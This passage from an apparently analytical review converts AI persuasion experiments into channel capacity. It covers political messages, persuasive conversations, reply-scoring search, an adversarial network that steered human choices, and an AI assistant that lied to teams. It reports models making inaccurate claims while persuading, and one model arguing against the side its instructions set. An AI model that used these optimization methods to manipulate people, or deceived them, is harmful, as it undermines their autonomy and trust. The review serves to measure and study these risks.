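The averages are thus two standard deviations apart, so the exact formula for two equally likely inputs with normal noise gives a capacity of 0.49 bits. Someone who saw only the total could be right 84% of the time about which text everyone had received, compared with 50.5% for someone who saw a single answer. The 10,000 individual capacities add up to 0.72 bits, more than the total carries, because everyone received the same text and their answers partly repeat the same information.

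With more people, an AI could aim for more than two distinguishable totals. Among a million people, the same 1-point effect moves the total by 10,000, or 20 standard deviations. The AI could aim for five totals, spaced five standard deviations apart, by sending the more persuasive text to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the people. Chance would rarely cause one total to be mistaken for another, so the total would carry about 2.3 bits.

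How much such control matters depends on how people use the total. If the 10,000 people are voting and a majority decides, the second text raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 98%. If support instead starts at 55%, a rise to 56% changes the total by the same amount but doesn't change the winner.

News, advertising and economic shocks reach many people at once, so their answers are not independent. Suppose these shared events move everyone's probability of saying yes up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The standard deviation of the number who say yes then rises from 50 people to 112, and the capacity falls from 0.49 bits to 0.13. A correlation of only about 0.0004 between any two people's answers is enough to cause this. Adding readers averages out chance differences between individuals but not the effect of shared events, so even an unlimited number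 of readers couldn't raise the capacity above 0.16 bits.

An AI that could observe the shared events might recover some of the loss by sending a stronger text after bad news and a weaker one after good news. Conversation between readers could strengthen or weaken a text's effect, since friends may spread a message or talk each other out of it.

### Other measures of influence

The main argument for using bits is that one unit covers very different outcomes. A percentage-point effect on petition signing can't be compared directly with a reader correctly copying a password, but both have a channel capacity that can be expressed in bits. Capacity also includes pushes in both directions and changes in the spread of answers, and its upper limits can be derived from the text alone.

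*Information Theory and Cognition* recounts old objections to applying information theory to human behaviour. Shannon warned against careless use of the theory in other fields, and the psychologist Lee Cronbach argued against applying it indiscriminately to psychology. The review also notes that information theory deals with whole ensembles of messages, while the study of cognition deals with a particular message. An official can't work out how much harm one leaflet did from the capacity of all possible leaflets. For a known text and a known outcome, the treatment effect is more useful and, unlike a count of bits, shows the direction of the change.

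A small capacity is also easy to misread. Shannon proved that a sender can communicate almost without error at any rate below capacity, but only by spreading each message over many uses of the channel. At 0.034 bits per reader, an AI couldn't determine what any one reader does. At best, it could send about one reliable bit for every 30 readers, using an elaborate code spread across a very large number of them. *Advances in Shannon-based communications and computations approaches to understanding information processing* describes a code that comes close to Shannon's limit with blocks of 10 million bits, and no campaign would write to people that way.

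If an observer fears one particular outcome, such as the missile launch, the natural measure is the highest probability of that outcome that any available text can achieve. Multiplying this probability by the harm gives an expected loss, which accounts for the stakes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* comes close to this measure by reporting that 48% of initial opponents became supporters after talking with the AI. The measure needs a baseline, because the outcome might have happened without the text. The observer must also name the outcome in advance, which is hard to do for an AI whose aims are unknown.

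Campaigns often care most about cost per person moved, which can rank two methods in the opposite order from a count of bits. In an invented example, a campaign has $1,000 to spend on a population of a million, half of whom already support its cause.

| | Conversations | Leaflets |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per reader | 10 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Readers reached | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Effect on each reader | 10 pp | 0.5 pp |
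| Extra supporters | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per extra supporter | $1 | 20 cents |
| Capacity per reader | 0.0073 bits | 0.000018 bits |
| Sum of the readers' capacities | 73 bits | 18 bits |
| Shift in total support | 2 standard deviations | 10 standard deviations |

For the same money, leaflets win five times as many supporters as the conversations, so a campaign that wants many supporters gains more from leaflets. The conversations have four times the summed capacity, which would matter to an AI that wanted to control which individuals support the cause and so sent different texts to different people.

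### What a rational reader would allow

All these measures take readers' reactions as given. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) instead analyzes how far a sender can influence someone who reasons correctly and knows how the sender chooses messages. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. The judge initially puts the chance of guilt at 30% and convicts if it is at least 50%. The prosecutor must choose an investigation in advance and report its result truthfully.

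With no investigation, the judge never convicts. A perfect investigation leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Guilty defendants then make up 30% of all cases, and innocent defendants who are incriminated make up another 30%. An incriminating report therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is enough for the judge to convict, so 60% of cases end in conviction.

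No other investigation can do better. Averaged over all possible reports, the judge's later belief must equal the initial 30%. If more than 60% of the reports left the judge at least 50% sure of guilt, the average would be above 30%. In general, the highest achievable probability that a reader acts is the reader's initial belief divided by the belief at which the reader acts, capped at 100%.

The prosecutor's channel nevertheless has a capacity of one full bit, because the judge convicts after every incriminating report and acquits after every other one. But the prosecutor can't use that bit freely. If the investigation incriminated everyone, a judge who knew this would ignore its reports, and the capacity would fall to zero. Real readers may not know how an AI selects its arguments, and may fail to discount them even if they do, so the 60% limit need not hold for them. However, a capacity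 calculated from an experiment depends on readers reacting to each text as they did in the experiment, even after the AI changes how often it uses each one. That assumption is safer for a single conversation with an unfamiliar AI than for an AI whose readers have had time to learn how it selects its texts.

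## Single written messages, and how few of them have been tested

The simplest way for an AI to influence people through text is to write one message and send it unchanged to every reader. This is open-loop text, meaning that the AI can't adjust it to the reader's replies. Researchers can show fixed messages to thousands of people at low cost, so they can compare many texts in one experiment. Even so, the largest experiment described here covered only 720 messages across ten topics. As before, the conversions into bits and the worked examples are new calculations.

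### Larger models and 720 messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether larger language models write more persuasive political messages. Two of the 24 models were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models in early 2024. The other 22 were freely downloadable and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers gave these 22 the same further training, on 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences at this stage would not distort the comparison. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college.

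The experiment ran in April and May 2024 with 25,982 American adults. Of these, 75% read one message written by AI, 5% read one written by a person, and 20% read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns. On the curve the researchers had planned to fit, making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points. A flatter curve fitted the data better, and it predicts that a model 100 times larger than the assumed size of the biggest ones would gain only 1.25 points. A third curve, which fitted less well, allows a gain of as much as 5 points, so the prediction depends heavily on the choice of curve. The preprint of the same experiment was titled *Evidence of a log scaling law for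 political persuasion* (2024), but the team used the looser phrase "diminishing returns" in the published article.

The researchers also looked for features of the messages that could explain why larger models were more persuasive. A message was more persuasive if it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the side it was assigned, but its length, reading level, moral language and emotional language did not predict persuasiveness. Small models often failed to meet these three requirements, while the two commercial models always met them and so had no room to improve on this measure. The team warns that this explanation is tentative, because they did not randomly assign which messages met the requirements.

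This result is only about model size. None of these models had special training in persuasion, and *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that such training can let a small model match a much larger one. Models released since 2024 also differ from these in much more than size, so the flat curve is a poor guide to how persuasive they are.

The article's fit statistics imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, so 5.77 points is an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. At that effect size, the choice between sending such a message and sending nothing has a capacity of about 0.0067 bits. Every message argued for the same side of its issue, so this figure covers persuasion in only one direction.

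### Messages by AI and messages by people

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments conducted at the end of 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated the policy again. Some read messages written by the older models GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, while control participants read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing. In the first two experiments, others read messages by ordinary people, who had competed for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive text.

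| Policy | Effect of AI messages | Effect of human messages | Capacity of AI message against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 points | 3.36 points | 0.0026 bits |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 points | 2.35 points | 0.0007 bits |
| Four other policies | 3.15 points | not tested | 0.0020 bits |

The last column again assumes a standard deviation of 30 points. The differences between AI and human writers were well within what chance could produce. Readers rarely suspected that an AI had written the messages, and about 94% of those who saw an AI message about assault weapons thought a person had written it.

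*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined these two comparisons with ten others. The twelve estimates came from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so the data showed no clear difference. Results varied between studies, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance.

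The researchers tested whether the model, the topic or the format of the exchange explained this disagreement. None made a significant difference on its own. When they tested all three together, conversations did much better than single messages, but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also did better than GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues warn that with only twelve estimates and six quantities to fit, such an analysis can easily produce a pattern that is just coincidence. Their search also ended in May 2025, before the experiment in which an AI raised more donations than professional canvassers.

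The meta-analysis's average of 0.02 is the difference between AI and human persuaders, and both could still have large effects on readers. In channel terms, the choice between an AI author and a human one carries about 0.00007 bits, whatever the capacity of either author's texts.

### Why an average over messages is not a capacity

All these experiments group many different texts together and report their average effect, but capacity depends on the texts with the most extreme effects. Suppose an AI writes 100 messages about a policy that half the public supports. Fifty of them raise support to 60%, and the other fifty backfire and lower it to 40%. The average effect is zero, but an AI that knew which messages raised support and which lowered it would have a channel with a capacity of 0.029 bits.

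Comparisons between methods of writing can also hide variation between individual messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to individual readers were persuasive, but not detectably more so than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for customized messages. The tailored and generic messages had similar average effects, but the best message of one kind could still be much more persuasive than the best of the other.

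Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the effects of the 720 messages varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points after allowing for chance, topic and model. The gap between an average message and one that is one standard deviation better is therefore slightly larger than the gain from making the model ten times bigger. Part of this spread probably comes from small models that wrote nonsense or argued for the wrong side, so competent messages may differ less.

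Researchers have known for decades that a small sample of texts can mislead. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized studies that tested a few words and drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics accounted for chance in the choice of participants but not of words. In 1983, Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs made a similar argument about persuasion research. If one frightening message persuades more people than one factual message, the reason may be fear or any other difference between the two texts.

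Suppose that frightening and factual messages are equally persuasive on average, and that a researcher picks one of each at random. Given the spread of 3.42 points, their true effects will typically differ by about 3.9 points. With enough readers, this gap will be statistically significant, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that one kind of message works better. Recruiting more readers only makes that conclusion look more certain. Testing 50 messages of each kind would reduce the typical gap between the two averages to about 0.5 points.

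The comparison of 24 models has the same limitation. Each model's average rests on 30 messages, so chance variation in which messages it produced adds about 0.6 points of uncertainty, however many people read them. The human benchmark had only ten messages, one for each topic, which raises the uncertainty to about 1.1 points if human messages vary as much as the models' do. An earlier study had found those ten messages persuasive, so they don't represent what an average person would write.

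The political scientists Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale compared hundreds of arguments for and against British policies. They found that types of rhetoric, such as moral appeals and appeals to expertise, differed modestly in average persuasiveness, but arguments of the same type varied widely. Comparing a few broad categories can therefore understate how much the effects of possible texts vary. The eight strategies in the petition experiments had similar average effects, but individual conversations within a strategy may have varied much more.

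### The best of many messages

If researchers knew how message effects were distributed, they could estimate how well the best untested message would do. Suppose the average message raises support by 10 percentage points, and true effects follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows the expected effect of the best message in samples of different sizes. The last column gives the capacity of a choice between that message and a neutral text that leaves support at 50%.

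| Number of messages | Expected effect of the best one | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 pp | 0.007 bits |
| 8 | 12.8 pp | 0.012 bits |
| 100 | 15.0 pp | 0.017 bits |
| 1,000 | 16.5 pp | 0.020 bits |
| 1 million | 19.7 pp | 0.029 bits |
| 1 billion | 22.2 pp | 0.038 bits |

When n is very large, the best of n messages beats the average by roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations. This grows slowly, so going from eight messages to a million adds only about 7 points. But because capacity depends on the square of the effect, the best of a million still carries about four times as much information as an average message. If the AI could find an equally strong message against the policy, it could move support between about 30% and 70%, for a capacity of 0.115 bits out of the 1 bit that a yes-or-no outcome allows.

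These figures depend on the normal curve holding almost five standard deviations above the average, where nobody has any data. The next table compares the normal curve with two other distributions that have the same average and standard deviation. One is a uniform distribution, in which all effects between two fixed limits are equally likely. The other is a Laplace distribution, in which extreme effects are much more common than on a normal curve.

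| Distribution of effects | Best of 8 | Best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely between fixed limits | 12.7 pp | 13.5 pp |
| Normal | 12.8 pp | 19.7 pp |
| Laplace | 12.9 pp | 29.4 pp |

An experiment with eight messages could not tell these cases apart, although their predictions for a million messages range from 13.5 to 29.4 points.

There are reasons to expect something closer to the first row. Nobody can persuade people who already agree, and some opponents won't change their minds whatever they read, so as a message gets better, fewer persuadable readers are left. Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling for single messages at about 12 points on average across issues, though they say models trained to persuade might exceed it. A million messages from one model are also unlikely to be a million separate attempts, since many will repeat the same arguments in slightly different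 words.

On the other hand, sampling at random is a poor way to write a good message. A skilled author revises a promising draft, and an AI could do the same. Revision might produce a much better message than the best of a million first drafts.

### Finding the best message

An AI can use the best message only if it can identify it. Suppose researchers test each message on 625 people. For a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, the measured effect will typically be off by about 2 points, even if the researchers know the control group's rate exactly. Testing a million messages this way would take 625 million readers.

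As in the search for the best mix of texts, chance error makes the apparent winner look better than it is. If true effects follow a normal curve, the best guess at the winner's true effect is

average + (observed effect − average) × σ² / (σ² + e²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is the typical chance error in measuring one message. In this example both are 2 points, so the fraction is one half. With eight messages, the apparent winner will score about 14.0 points on average, but its true effect will average only 12.0. That is also below the 12.8 points of the message that is really the best, since the researchers will often pick the wrong one.

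The error is much larger when each text has few readers. The 720 messages averaged about 27 readers each, so a single message's measured effect could easily be wrong by 6 points. If we ignore differences between topics and models, we would expect the top message to score about 27 points but have a true effect of about 11. The experiment was large enough to estimate how much messages vary but far too small to identify the best one. The problem is milder with only eight candidates and thousands of participants, but it still applies to the combined strategy that came first in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

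An easier approach is to ask people to predict which messages will work. Bai and colleagues asked 300 people for each of two policies to choose the most persuasive of five AI messages. The chosen messages beat randomly selected ones by 0.94 points, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.88, so the benefit may have been zero.

A perfect judge choosing from five messages would gain 1.16 standard deviations, or 2.3 points if the messages had a true spread of 2 points. The human judges achieved about 40% of that gain. With the same skill and a million messages to read, they would pick one with an effect of about 14 points, while a perfect judge would pick one with an effect of about 20. A better judge would get closer to 20, but Bai and colleagues cite other research that also found ordinary people poor at predicting which political messages would persuade.

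### Experiments that search as they go

Researchers can learn more from a limited number of readers if they stop showing weak messages early. In an adaptive experiment, they use the results so far to decide which message the next reader sees. Many such designs treat this choice as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must divide a fixed number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the one that has paid best.

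Suppose researchers have 64 messages and 32,000 readers. If they divide the readers equally among the messages, each message gets 500, and its measured rate will typically be off by 2.2 points. If they instead split the readers equally across six rounds and drop the worse half of the messages after each round, the last two messages will have about 5,250 readers each, and the typical error will fall to 0.7 points.

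The drawback is that only 83 people read each message in the first round, so the typical error is 5.5 points. If messages really differ by only 2 or 3 points, the researchers may easily drop the best one in that round. They would still need to test the finalists on new readers.

A campaign can discard every text that lowers support for its cause, but someone measuring how far text can steer people also needs to keep the texts that lower support the most.

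Most bandit methods also choose from a fixed list of texts. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) tries to remove this limit by having a bandit algorithm choose the type of message while a language model writes the text. Participants received daily messages encouraging exercise from one of five systems, including this combination, a bandit alone, a language model alone and a random choice. They accepted the combined system's messages about as well as those from the language model alone. The trial measured ratings of motivation and usefulness, so it doesn't show whether choosing messages this way made anyone exercise more.

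### An adversary that learned to steer choices

The most ambitious searches use a model of the reader to test inputs before any person sees them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this for three simple computer games. They first trained a neural network on records of normal play to predict people's choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices towards a chosen goal, and tested the adversary on new participants.

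| Game | What the adversary controlled | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which square would earn a reward on each turn | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key for one shape but not another | The order of the shapes | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing money with a partner | How much money the partner returned | 209 and 155 | The adversary earned more, or made earnings more equal, depending on its goal |

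In the first game, people saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward and a sad face if it didn't. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't reward the target every time. In simulations, it got around this rule by rewarding the target early on, then assigning rewards to the other square once the player had settled on the target and was unlikely to find them. If the player switched, it briefly made the target more rewarding again.

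There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each square over 100 turns, so no experiment could test more than a tiny fraction of them on people. The adversary could still find effective ones because it was trained on simulated players and adjusted the rewards to each person's choices. That adjustment makes it a closed-loop method, unlike a fixed message.

In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary was open-loop, meaning it chose the order of the shapes in advance. It put more of the rare ones towards the end, where people tended to make more mistakes. This increased errors by 2.2, a much smaller effect than in the first game. The games differ in too many other ways to tell whether adapting to each player explains the difference.

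The third game had ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The adversary received triple the investment and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings returned a lot at first to build trust, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to equalize earnings, produced a smaller gap between the players than random repayments did, so the same method can also serve a cooperative goal.

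We can convert the first game's result into bits if we assume the adversary would be equally successful with either square as its target. A player's choice on a random turn would then match the target 70% of the time, which gives a capacity of 0.119 bits, about 18 times that of an average message in the 24-model experiment. However, the 50% baseline comes from the equal number of rewards on each square rather than from measurements of a control group.

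The adversary did slightly worse with people than with simulated players, who chose the target 76.4% of the time. One possible reason is that the people who supplied the training data differed from those in the final test. Another is that an adversary pushes players into situations that rarely arise in normal play, so the model has little data on them. Success also depended on which model the adversary was trained on. Simulated players chose the target only 58.1% of the time when they faced an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm.

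*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 reanalysis by George, Iyer and colleagues, examined the first two games with a much smaller neural network, whose workings are easier to interpret. For each situation in a game, they calculated the preference a player would eventually settle into if that situation kept repeating. In the first game, the adversary reversed this preference for choices that earned nothing, from −0.24 to +1.11 on a scale where zero means indifference. George and colleagues report in a second abstract that the adversary had no detectable effect on how people responded to rewards. These results fit the adversary's strategy of keeping people on the target square while giving them few rewards.

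They also found that 36% of people resisted the manipulation, and that a person's normal behaviour predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. They suggest using these predictions to identify vulnerable users before any manipulation begins. The correlation may be partly an artefact if they measured susceptibility as a change from normal behaviour. Someone whose starting score was too low by chance would then seem to change more, which would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated.

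None of the inputs in these games was text. A smiling face has a known and immediate effect on what a player wants to do next, while an argument about tax policy can fail in many ways. The adversary also learned from hundreds of people repeatedly making the same simple choice. To search for persuasive texts in this way, researchers would need a model to predict people's reactions to messages quite unlike any in its training data. Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency.

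A later experiment came closer to the case of an AI that only writes. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an adversary acted through an AI assistant's answers to teams of people, and the version with a learned model of the team significantly lowered the teams' scores. The experiment involved only 25 teams and compared their scores with a projection from earlier rounds, instead of with the scores of teams whose assistant stayed honest.

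## Conversations that adapt to the reader

The writer of a fixed message has to guess what readers will find convincing. In a conversation, an AI receives each reply before it writes again, so it can drop an argument that failed or answer an unexpected objection. This makes conversation a closed-loop channel. As before, the conversions into bits and the worked examples are new calculations. Except where noted, they assume that individual answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the 24-model experiment on fixed messages.

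### Why feedback can help a sender

Suppose every reader has one doubt about a policy, either its cost or its fairness, and the two doubts are equally common. A message that answers the reader's doubt raises the chance of support from 50% to 70%, while a message about the other doubt changes nothing. A fixed message on either subject raises average support to 60%, and the choice between that message and a neutral text has a capacity of 0.0073 bits. An AI that first asks what worries the reader can pick the right argument every time, which raises average support to 70% and the capacity to 0.030 bits, about four times as much.

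A longer fixed message could answer both doubts and work equally well if readers finished it. Because extra text can replace feedback, it is hard to tell which of the two gives conversations their advantage.

Feedback helps because the reader's doubt persists from one message to the next, so an early reply shows how the reader will react later. Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback cannot raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, in which earlier uses have no effect on later ones. That result doesn't apply to conversations, because earlier messages affect how people respond to later ones.

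The input to a closed-loop channel is a strategy, meaning a rule for what to write after each possible series of replies. If an AI sends three messages and chooses each from two options, there are 2³ = 8 fixed sequences. If the reader can also give one of two replies after each message, there are 2⁷ = 128 strategies, because a strategy specifies one choice for the first message, two for the second and four for the third, one for each possible series of replies so far. These strategies include the eight fixed sequences, so the option of using feedback can never lower the capacity.

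### Directed information

Measuring influence from message to message is harder because the reader also influences the AI. Suppose a reader answers yes or no with equal probability, for reasons of their own, and the AI repeats the answer back. The mutual information between the AI's text and the reader's answer is then 1 bit, even though the AI had no influence on the answer. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) points out that feedback raises mutual information because it adds correlation.

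Directed information corrects for this. According to *Directed Information* (2026), James Massey defined it in its present form in 1990, and the idea goes back to work by Hans Marko in the 1960s. For n messages X and n replies Y, it is

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁).

For each reply, the sum counts only what the AI's messages so far add to a prediction based on the reader's earlier replies. Messages written after a reply don't count towards it, so the AI that merely repeats answers scores zero. Without feedback, directed information equals ordinary mutual information, as *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (2013) notes. *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback* (Kim, 2018) proves that for channels whose output depends on noise and a limited number of recent inputs, the capacity with feedback is the highest achievable rate of directed information.

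In most persuasion experiments, researchers randomly assign the AI's instructions before the conversation begins and measure the reader's opinion after it ends. The instructions cannot depend on the reader's replies, so ordinary mutual information between the instructions and the final opinion measures the influence correctly, and the formulas for fixed messages still apply.

### Conversations compared with fixed messages

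*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in 2025, is the largest test of AI conversation so far. It covers three experiments with 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The researchers report 76,977 participants, but a summary of the published article gives 42,357, so the larger number probably counts some people more than once.

British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political position, discussed it with an AI instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. For comparison, other participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by one of two OpenAI models.

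| Model | Effect of fixed message | Effect of conversation | Capacity with message | Capacity with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | 9.0 pp | 0.007 bits | 0.016 bits |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | 10.5 pp | 0.010 bits | 0.022 bits |

Conversation moved opinion about 50% more than a message did, which more than doubled the capacity in bits. Each capacity is calculated for a choice between persuading the reader and leaving them alone.

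The conversations may have been more persuasive because they contained much more text than the messages and took up more of the reader's time, rather than because of feedback. To isolate feedback, researchers could show some readers a full conversation's worth of messages that the AI had written for somebody else. In an earlier, smaller American study, Argyle and colleagues found that messages that encouraged readers to interact were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which also casts doubt on feedback as the explanation. The British experiments are large enough to establish that this kind of conversation is more persuasive than a short message, but they don't show why.

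### Training, instructions and model size

The same experiments tested several ways to make a conversational AI more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Choosing each reply with a scoring model, freely downloadable AI models | 2.3 pp |
| Choosing each reply with a scoring model, commercial AI models | 0.6 pp |
| Further training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 pp (compatible with chance) |
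| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 pp |
| Giving the AI information about the reader | 0.4 pp |

The scoring model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This partly solves the search problem that makes the best fixed message so hard to find, because a program judges the drafts instead of extra readers. With this method, a model of 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies resembled one another and left the scoring model little to choose from. The researchers regard their results as a minimum for this method because all the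 candidates at a given turn followed the same instructions, and a system that could also switch strategy would have more variety to select from.

The team gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. The AI moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to provide facts and evidence. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out and listens to the reader's views before arguing, did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Deep canvassing relies on feedback more than the other strategies do, so this result would be surprising if conversation worked mainly because the AI learns about the reader. The small gain from information about the reader also suggests that adaptation was not the main source of the effect.

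Model size mattered, but less than how developers trained the model afterwards. Among models that had received identical further training, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Commercial models, which developers train in different and undisclosed ways, showed no reliable trend. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.2 points the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

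The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be with the best combination of these methods. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, basing each prediction on other conversations so that lucky results wouldn't inflate the estimate. Those 500 conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. The 15.9-point effect converts to 0.049 bits, and the 9.4-point effect to 0.018 bits. If the AI could push equally hard in the opposite direction, this combination would have a capacity of about 0.18 bits.

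### More claims and less accuracy

The methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it state more facts, or apparent facts. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the experimental conditions.

When the AI made more claims, a larger share of them were usually false. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

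The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the team told a large model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, also denied that lies are more compelling than the truth. So a rule against false claims might only slightly reduce an AI's influence on political questions, since there are usually plenty of true arguments on either side.

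### Elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had participants talk with an AI that argued for one of the leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Talking with a pro-Harris AI for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. Rand said that roughly one in 10 respondents in those countries, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

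If the spread is 30 points, a 10-point shift carries 0.020 bits and a 3.9-point shift carries 0.003 bits. The spread is probably smaller among people who all favour the same candidate, in which case both figures are too low. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris.

The AI argued for both sides in these elections, but it may not be able to push a given voter equally far in both directions. A committed Trump supporter can hardly move further towards Trump, so the total range over which the AI could move that voter may be little more than the shift measured in one direction. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in real campaigns, where people might not know.

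### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues avoided this imbalance in their conspiracy experiments, because every participant had named a theory and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. In three of the four experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence for whichever side it argued.

| Model | Change when AI argued for | Change when AI argued against | Gap | Capacity |
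|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 25.7 | 0.23 bits |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 24.8 | 0.25 bits |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 15.5 | 0.08 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.3 | about 0.4 bits |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 39.4 | about 0.3 bits |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 41.4 | about 0.2 bits |

The conversion to bits depends on which standard deviation is used. Costello and colleagues scale their effects by the standard deviation of beliefs before the conversation, which was about 11 points. It was that small only because the researchers had excluded everyone with a firm opinion. Using it would give a capacity of 0.56 bits for the model without safeguards, which is far too high.

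The noise in this channel is the variation in how people react to the same treatment, which can be estimated from the published confidence intervals. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations, divided by the square root of the number of people, on either side of the average. With 546 people in each group, the intervals imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 17 points when the AI argued for the theory and 24 when it argued against it, or 21 when pooled. The 25.7-point gap is 1.24 pooled standard deviations. For two equally likely inputs with normal noise, the exact formula gives a capacity of 0.23 bits, with a range of 0.19 to 0.27 from sampling error in the gap.

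This calculation assumes that the observer knows what each person believed beforehand. For someone who saw only the final rating, the added noise would reduce the capacity to about 0.19 bits. With the 30-point spread assumed for the political experiments, it would be 0.12 bits. The figures for the last three models in the table are rougher because they assume equal groups of only about 160 people each.

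If the researchers had compared the AI arguing for the theory only with a neutral conversation that left beliefs unchanged, the same spread would have given 0.07 bits instead of 0.23.

Without safeguards, the AI's arguments for a theory mostly produced modest increases in belief, while its arguments against one produced fewer small changes and more very large ones, a difference the averages don't show. Belief changed by at least 40 points for 16% of people who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it.

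Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to increase belief in participants' theories by about two-thirds, whereas false claims gave little advantage in the political experiments. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false, so an AI limited to the truth had much less to say for them than it would for an ordinary policy. In about 15% of conversations, the AI made no real attempt to promote the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as without the accuracy rule. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

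Unlike the other recent models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against theories the researchers told it to promote, and average belief in them fell by 14 points. Opposite instructions therefore moved belief in the same direction. Someone who controlled only the instructions would have had less influence over the outcome, even though the model was persuasive.

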